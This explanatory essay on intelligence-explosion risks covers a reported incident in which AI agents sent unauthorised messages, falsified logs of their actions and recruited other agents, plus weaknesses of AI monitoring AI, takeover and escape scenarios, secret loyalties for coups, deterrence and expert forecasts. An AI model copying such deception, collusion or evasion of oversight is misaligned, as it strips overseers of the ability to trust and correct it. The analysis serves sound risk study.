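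The incident was far from a takeover, let alone extinction. A timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* shows that most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and over 7% of the records investigators examined contained false entries, but these were small, obvious trials. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

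Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a truly rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. It also raises the question of whether the AI would have resisted if OpenAI had tried to turn it off before it could get a good score, but the incident doesn't show whether it would have.

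Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. Platformer reported that she wrote that the behavior under investigation seemed more than 50% of the way to a complete AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research.

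Her 50% is an impression rather than a measurement, and the remaining part includes the hardest requirements. The agents would have to hide from people for months, keep control of computers that people could switch off, and gain power outside the company. OpenAI found that its models can be over a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when they run with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is reassuring about public products, but an intelligence explosion would happen inside the companies, where OpenAI's protections were weaker.

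### What an explosion adds

AI could take control even without an intelligence explosion if companies built dangerous systems at today's pace. An explosion would make mistakes harder to catch and give people less time to correct them.

In OpenAI's case, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message, on 12 May, and the alarm on 19 July. If AI were improving ten times as fast, almost two years of progress at today's pace would happen in those 68 days. The company might have built several new generations of AI before anyone noticed the problem.

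Stopping would also set a company back further. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In an explosion, a company that paused for ten weeks could fall almost two years behind a rival that kept going, so it would be under great pressure to continue.

There would also be too few experts for the amount of work. In less than a week, 1,200 agents produced the 70,000 messages, which would take one person 146 eight-hour days to read at one message a minute. A company in the middle of an explosion could have millions of agents. It would also change its methods quickly, so an expert who spent three months learning how a model worked might find that the company had already replaced it.

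People would then have to rely on AI to check AI, as the METR and Redwood investigators already did. They had more than a thousand very long records to examine and only six days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. They did not notice it lying but, according to Platformer, were not confident they would have.

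Using several AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those actions will get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same 10%. During an intelligence explosion, a company would probably build its checkers from the same family of models as the systems they check, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

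### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the strongest version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They propose an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

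The book's main claim is that nobody could correct a mistake after building a superintelligence. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", Yudkowsky and Soares write. Their argument does not rely on an intelligence explosion. Kraus describes the comparisons they use. Some faults in a space probe appear only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it. A nuclear reaction can get out of control faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for any gap. A superintelligence would combine all these problems, and the attacker could be the system itself.

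They also argue that people can know a superintelligence would win without knowing how. Cavalry soldiers from 1825 could not have imagined a modern army's weapons, but would still have lost to it. The Argument's reviewer agrees, comparing human plans to contain a superintelligence to a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent in a room.

The book illustrates the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers and releases a seemingly mild virus. The virus gives people cancer, and they turn to AI for cures.

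One reply is that AI will improve gradually and give people warnings. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fast, humanity will have more than one try. She says the book's argument depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, an idea the book barely defends. Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on such a leap.

Bensinger answers with an analogy. Suppose a ruler tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army will be large enough for a coup anyway, and tests of the general's loyalty before then will not reliably show what he will do afterward.

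The analogy shows that slow progress alone does not make AI safe, but earlier tests can still be useful. A ruler who watched the general for years could learn how he behaved when he thought he was alone, and whether he had disobeyed orders when the stakes were low. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI similar information, and the company responded by monitoring its research more closely. But it had missed the signs in May, and warnings help only if someone acts on them. In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill says his best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He thinks this may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some others who worry about a takeover.

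Kraus also finds the lack of warnings in Sable's story unrealistic. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. When AI did prove the hypothesis, in November 2026, developers were already publishing long safety evaluations and California required them to report serious incidents. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what to report. OpenAI had built the main model in the Hugging Face incident only for internal research.

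Kraus suggests the best reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up safety research, with each generation of AI helping to make the next one safe. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts at one safety research problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the whole safety problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

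Checking AI's solutions to safety problems can be easier than some people claim. People can often check an answer they could not have found, as with computer-checked proofs. It is also fairly easy to test whether a new method catches more lies in today's models. But fully testing whether a future superintelligence will stay friendly would require building one. AI could therefore help with many smaller problems, but nobody knows whether solving them would be enough to keep a superintelligence friendly.

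A third reply is that AI might be unable to kill everyone even if it tried. Kraus stresses that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would have blocked several of Sable's moves. A hostile AI would also face many of the delays that slow cancer research, since it would have to test new technology in the real world and build factories to make it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn far more from each experiment and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

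Other AI systems might also hinder a superintelligence. Billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time anyone built one, and some might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agents would cooperate with one another instead, because people would not know how to control them either. The Hugging Face incident supports both views. More than 50 agents joined the first discussions within a few hours, but some of those that found the messages refused to help.

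### Weapons designed with AI

A terrorist group or a government could also cause a catastrophe with an AI system that did exactly as they asked. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Biological weapons are especially worrying because a virus copies itself, so a small group could start a pandemic.

AI could also speed up the design of vaccines, but people would still have to test them, make them and give them to one person at a time. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, but regulators authorised it only eleven months later.

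Even an instantly designed vaccine could arrive too late for many people. If each infected person infected two others within five days, a single case would lead to about a thousand new infections after 50 days, a million after 100 and a billion after 150. During the COVID pandemic, the world gave about 40 million vaccine doses a day at its fastest. At that rate, giving one dose to each of the world's 8.3 billion people would take almost seven months. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so this example overstates how fast a virus would spread.

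This problem is smaller in computer security, because a software fix can travel over the internet as fast as an attack. Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack there, although organisations may be slow to install the fixes.

People can also defend against viruses without designing anything new, by stockpiling masks, cleaning the air in buildings and isolating the sick. These would save some people even if a vaccine came too late, and a virus might never reach some remote islands. Killing everyone would therefore be much harder than killing millions. An attacker would probably have to keep attacking the survivors, which few people would want to do. A misaligned AI might have a reason to, so the two routes to extinction can overlap, as they do in Sable's story.

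*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

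So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The result suggests that a lack of practical skill limits would-be attackers, much as the need for laboratory work limits cancer researchers. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill.

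AI companies set thresholds for this danger and report on them in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and its higher one concerns new types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The public can use the model underlying Mythos 5.2 only as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards. OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds, and in July 2025 it began treating its strongest models as having reached the lower one, as a precaution.

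Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An intelligence explosion would make such a jump more likely. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does today, a company that tested its models every three months would miss two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, between tests. A model could then become able to help design new weapons before the company had built safeguards against misuse.

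Safeguards also work best on models that a company runs on its own computers, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. An intelligence explosion inside one company could widen that gap for a while. Governments could use the extra time to prepare vaccines and other defences, but only if the company told them what its models could do.

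## Could it leave power in a few hands or start a war?

A company that hid what its models could do would have a tool nobody else had, and its leaders could use it to take power. They could do this with AI that did what they asked, so the danger does not depend on misalignment. A rival government that feared such a lead might attack while it still could. Most people would probably survive either outcome, although a war could kill a great many.

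### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the best-known argument about seizures of power, starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In 1973, the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations helped turn opinion against Nixon, who left office ten months later.

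AI workers could remove this check. Davidson and colleagues describe systems far more capable than today's, which would surpass top experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design and could control robots that replace soldiers. A plotter would not have to replace a whole army with them, because some of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010 used tiny forces. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

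Such small groups won because the rest of the army stood aside. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to be. Robots would have that loyalty only if their designers built it in. But as long as most of the army was human, those soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for a president's robots than for fellow soldiers.

### Loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

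Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take over. One is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. They are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. Some might then carry out an illegal order, even though no one was planning a coup when the army bought them.

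Another is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users but works for someone else. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of AI. That generation would pass it on to its successors, until one of them controlled weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but this deception is still basic and easy to discover. Building a secret loyalty into a major model today would also take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

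The last is exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them. If a few executives or officials had sole use of superhuman AI, they could use it to hack into an army's automated weapons or to plan how to gain power.

An intelligence explosion would most directly worsen the problem of exclusive access to the best AI. It would increase the leading company's advantage and let AI replace the researchers who currently need access to the best models for their work. It would also make secret loyalties easier to spread, because AI would build many generations of new AI in a short time with few people watching. Outside auditors might have only weaker AI to check the results.

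The risk of robots openly loyal to a would-be dictator depends less on an explosion, because an army would have to buy the robots first. If ten years of AI progress took one year, most soldiers might still be human at the end of that year. Fear of a rival's new weapons could speed up the purchases, but factories would still have to make the robots. A company could try to build its own army in secret, but Davidson and colleagues consider it more plausible that a company would first come to dominate ordinary industry, which would take longer and be easier to see.

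An elected leader might not need robots to seize power. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who has sole access to the best AI and uses it to win elections, watch the population and find legal grounds to prosecute opponents. The president then blames a foreign power for a cyberattack, declares an emergency and dissolves the legislature. Software could do nearly all of this, so such a takeover could quickly follow an intelligence explosion. But it would still depend on courts, police and voters going along with each step.

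Davidson and colleagues believe precautions could make the risk very low. They want AI to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to check it for secret loyalties, and armies to buy it from several suppliers. A powerful leader might remove these protections, but leaders also have a reason to keep them, since a rival could otherwise use AI to seize power.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

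Chan and colleagues write that checks on power work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. An intelligence explosion could give one developer that advantage, even if it started only slightly ahead.

Suppose two developers are three months apart. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so the leader has about 1.8 times as much as the follower. The leader then fully automates its research and immediately progresses ten times as fast. The follower does the same when it reaches the same level three months later. The table shows each developer's position relative to that level, in months of progress at the ordinary pace.

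| Months since the leader automated | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The follower is never more than three calendar months behind, but after three months the leader is ahead by two and a half years of ordinary progress, or roughly 300 times the follower's effective compute. The gap then stays the same while both progress at the same speed. It would grow if progress kept accelerating, and it would close within three months if the leader reached a limit that the follower could also reach.

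The leader might try to prevent that by spending its profits on more chips, lobbying for rules that restrict competitors, or using its AI to sabotage their training runs.

Theft is the quickest way to close the gap. If the follower stole the leader's model after two months, it would jump from −1 to 20 and could immediately automate its own research. It would still need enough chips to run as many copies as the leader. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

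Competitors also catch up by learning from published research and released products. Davidson and colleagues note that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so groups with less money can often match a leading model one to two years later. More than 20 groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months.

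That lag comes from a period of ordinary progress. If copying still took four months while the leader moved ten times as fast, open models would be 40 months behind at the ordinary pace of progress. Competitors would also have less to copy if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Leaks and copying are good reasons to doubt that one developer will be far ahead when an explosion starts, but weaker reasons to expect the others to keep up once it is under way.

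### Why a government might strike first

Even a large lead in AI might not let one country defeat another. The country that lost the race could have submarines armed with nuclear weapons, and control systems that aren't connected to the internet. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, and dozens might survive to be launched in retaliation.

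A government that is strong today but expects to be at its rival's mercy in a year may prefer to attack now, even if it isn't certain that waiting would mean defeat. The rival could promise not to abuse its advantage, but Delaney points out that nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was dominant. Even the leader's allies might reason this way, because they could fear that it would lose control of its AI.

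Most writing on this danger focuses on the United States and China. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, predicts that their race will intensify as AI approaches human-level ability across most tasks. Delaney argues that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

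*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear as a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country sought AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Knowing this, no country would try to race ahead.

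The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but here a country would act before its rival's AI was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries already have the means and motive to do this. They want governments to make it less dangerous by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and developing ways to inspect one another's projects.

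### Would the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent. A country could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so its rival would never have an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research is such a trigger, and that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

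However, automation has so far been incremental. AI's share of the research at Anthropic grew quickly in 2026, but there was no single day when a rival clearly should have objected.

The rival would also have to know what was happening. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can track chips and data centres more easily than new algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors. A software intelligence explosion would be particularly hard to detect because it could happen entirely on chips a company already had.

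Arnold fears that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Each side would also know that the other might attack out of fear, which gives both a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but say the race itself causes this problem and agreed inspections would reduce it. That is a fair reply, but it means the proposal is safest once rivals have already begun to cooperate.

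Even a well-informed country might fail to deter a rival by threatening to attack its AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that the rival loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the rival would at least have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. The country making the threat might also be too afraid of retaliation to carry it out. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be an even greater provocation.

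MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. MIRI's David Abecassis worries that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. The estimates of three to ten years' progress in one year support the longer timeline, although a government might need several months just to agree on what was happening.

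Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he calls the chance of a delay of six months or more. But his second estimate already includes that delay, so the first two alone imply a 42% chance of it. All three together imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which is the case most likely to lead to a wider war. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that the same threat could lead to either a slowdown or a war.

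Some researchers would rather make attacks less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making American AI development harder to disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. RAND's mathematical analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that the possibility of a first strike made the modelled race less stable, but that a shared risk of catastrophe could give both sides a reason to cooperate.

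### What players do in war games

War games offer some evidence on how people might behave. In the game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play AI companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the companies usually end up in a race, and they stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead from deploying their most powerful AI.

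*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND ran on how the American government should respond to a sudden advance in AI. Players who believed that the first country to build such AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Players in a game risk no lives, and the designers decide how powerful the imaginary AI will be, so the results are weak evidence of how often real governments would attack. They are better evidence that belief in a decisive advantage can push people towards aggression, whether or not the belief is true.

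### Could a regime last forever?

Every past dictator has eventually died or lost power. Heirs quarrel, generals change sides, workers strike and foreign armies invade. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of these threats. An AI system with the ruler's goals would not grow old. AI workers could replace the ruler's closest allies, and strikes would achieve little if the regime no longer needed the strikers. Foreign countries could still intervene, unless the regime dominated them or they had signed a lasting treaty not to interfere.

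Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, which is known as lock-in. Even a well-meaning government could cause it by instructing AI to enforce its moral views forever, making any mistakes in them permanent. If European governments had been able to do this in 1700, they might have preserved slavery.

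Some writers rank a seizure of power close to extinction mainly because it could be permanent. *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's post announcing the report, treats the risk as about as important as an AI takeover. Extinction is worse than other disasters partly because nobody can recover from it, and a regime that nobody could ever remove would also deny all future generations a say in how they live. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" if the wrong country wins the race.

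The comparison depends on how close to permanent the regime is. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have an even chance of collapsing within 14 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 1%, that period would grow to 69 years, which is terrible for those who live through it but far from forever. At 0.01%, it would be almost 7,000 years. Lasting lock-in would therefore require AI to prevent nearly every cause of collapse, including causes its designers had not foreseen.

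The AI would also have to keep the same goals through centuries of repairs and upgrades, but developers cannot yet reliably give even one generation of AI the goals they intend. A ruler who relied on it might eventually lose power to it. One commenter on Davidson's post argues that a coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI in order to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it.

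## How likely do researchers and forecasters think each outcome is?

None of these outcomes has happened, so nobody can estimate their chances from past cases. The only estimates are the judgements of researchers, forecasters and members of the public. Most of the surveys were about advanced AI in general, not an intelligence explosion, and many of the forecasts assume rapid AI progress.

### Catastrophe and dictatorship

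The most detailed recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, whom it calls experts. It asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Today, that would mean over 800 million deaths. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

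These estimates include catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity as well as those that kill everyone, so a forecaster's estimate for sudden extinction should be lower, perhaps much lower. They exclude a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive but powerless.

The median expert also gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute used each expert's two answers to calculate the share of the total risk they attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of almost every other danger, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

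Some panel members doubted that a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, because smaller ones would lead governments to act first. The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Fifty deaths is a low bar, since a single plane crash could kill that many people. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

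The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three will.

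This question only partly covers the danger that AI could concentrate power among a few people. The outcome forecast at 25% requires at least two more countries to come under authoritarian rule. A permanent dictatorship in the United States alone would therefore not count, but two elected governments becoming authoritarian would, even if both countries were democracies again by 2060.

### Health, wealth and happiness

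The institute asked the panel about benefits in its next round, from 16 June to 7 July. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median forecasts from the experts:

| | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
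| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If nobody in the United States died of cancer, life expectancy would rise by only about three years, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. That is a small part of the gain the experts expect, so they must also expect progress against heart disease and other causes of death. But they expect it by 2100, which is far slower than Amodei's five to ten years. Many panel members also doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high.

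Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some panel members feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and leave poorer ones without their usual path to development.

A century of progress in a decade would require productivity to grow by about 13% a year. The median expert on the panel gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050. This is some evidence that the panel doesn't expect such rapid progress, but the experts could still expect a burst of growth in the 2030s that ends before 2050.

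The panel doesn't expect any of this to make people noticeably happier. People worldwide rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are mostly about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progresses. Panel members noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID pandemic had changed this average much.

### What "rapid progress" assumes

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary of the rapid scenario includes prize-worthy novels, years of research finished in days or weeks, and new cancer cures that AI develops independently.

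Forecasts that assume rapid progress don't measure how likely AI is to find new cancer cures, because respondents have to assume that it already has. The scenario also doesn't specify how AI gained these abilities. Steady progress could produce such systems by 2030 without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could begin after 2030. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so laws or slow adoption might still keep people from using it.

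*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises the survey's scenarios. Panel members had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, but even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" could lead people to expect faster progress.

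Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that panel members had to pick the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI has since gone beyond parts of it. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. Forecasts for slow progress, such as the 2% chance of catastrophe, may therefore apply to a scenario that is already unlikely, at least in mathematics.

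Bouchard's other objection led to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 20% for the rapid scenario if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose it. In December 2025, the institute changed its report to describe the answers as predicted votes.

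Treating the predicted votes as probabilities gives a very rough estimate of the overall risk. Moderate progress would then have the remaining 49%. If the risk under moderate progress is between the slow scenario's 2% and the rapid scenario's 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%.

The format of a question can affect estimates more than the scenario does. Bouchard cites a survey the institute published in 2023, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy considers this a problem with measuring very small probabilities and says the institute is testing how much the format affects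 its panel.

### When AI will match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that beats a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could cost up to five times as much to run as human labour and still qualify.

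The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, which measures how large an impact is, whether good or bad. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts give a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

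The panel's record so far suggests that it may be too cautious about what AI will be able to do. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this was only five problems out of 15, but an earlier paper from the institute also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

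The institute designed that round to study whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by speeding up AI research. The questions covered signs such as programming skill, hiring at technology companies and the growth of data centres, none of which would show directly whether each improvement was speeding up the next.

### METR's study of a sudden acceleration

The study most relevant to an intelligence explosion is a 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

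The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

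The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median estimate was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

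In their explanations, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, and that AGI would greatly change energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether such an acceleration would mean AGI. They also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

The pilot had only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians considerably. METR warns that some figures are fragile because answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR doesn't consider the group representative of AI experts. The pilot shows that people who roughly agree about faster AI progress can disagree about its consequences, but it can't show how common either view is.

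### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey from October 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey predates models that reason at length and AI agents that can do much research, so its answers are now mainly useful as history. But no later survey has asked as many AI researchers about an intelligence explosion.

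The researchers considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Their median answer was that it had an "even chance" (defined in the survey as 41% to 60%) of being broadly correct.

Answers to other questions suggested a slower change. Grace and colleagues asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chance of AI becoming vastly better than people in all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. So the typical researcher thought an explosion was quite possible but not the most likely outcome.

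Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

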